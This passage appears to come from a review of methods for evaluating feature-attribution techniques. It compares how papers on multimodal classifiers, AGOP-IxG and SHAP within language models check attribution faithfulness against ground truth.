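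*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) guards against this in classifiers that read an image and a text together. It tests attributions only on inputs where the classifier followed the planted shortcut despite contrary evidence. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a looser safeguard. It derives the correct attribution scores from the rule that generated its data, trains a network on that data, and keeps only the examples that the network classifies correctly. The network can classify an example correctly using a somewhat different rule, so an attribution method could be scored lower for describing the network faithfully.

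*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) leaves the same doubt. It scores features inside a language model instead of words, and uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one edit to test whether SHAP picks out the features that the edit changed. SHAP's ranking score was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for removals, where 0.5 is chance. However, the output moved in the expected direction for just 77% of the removals, so for the rest it is unclear whether SHAP or the model was at fault.
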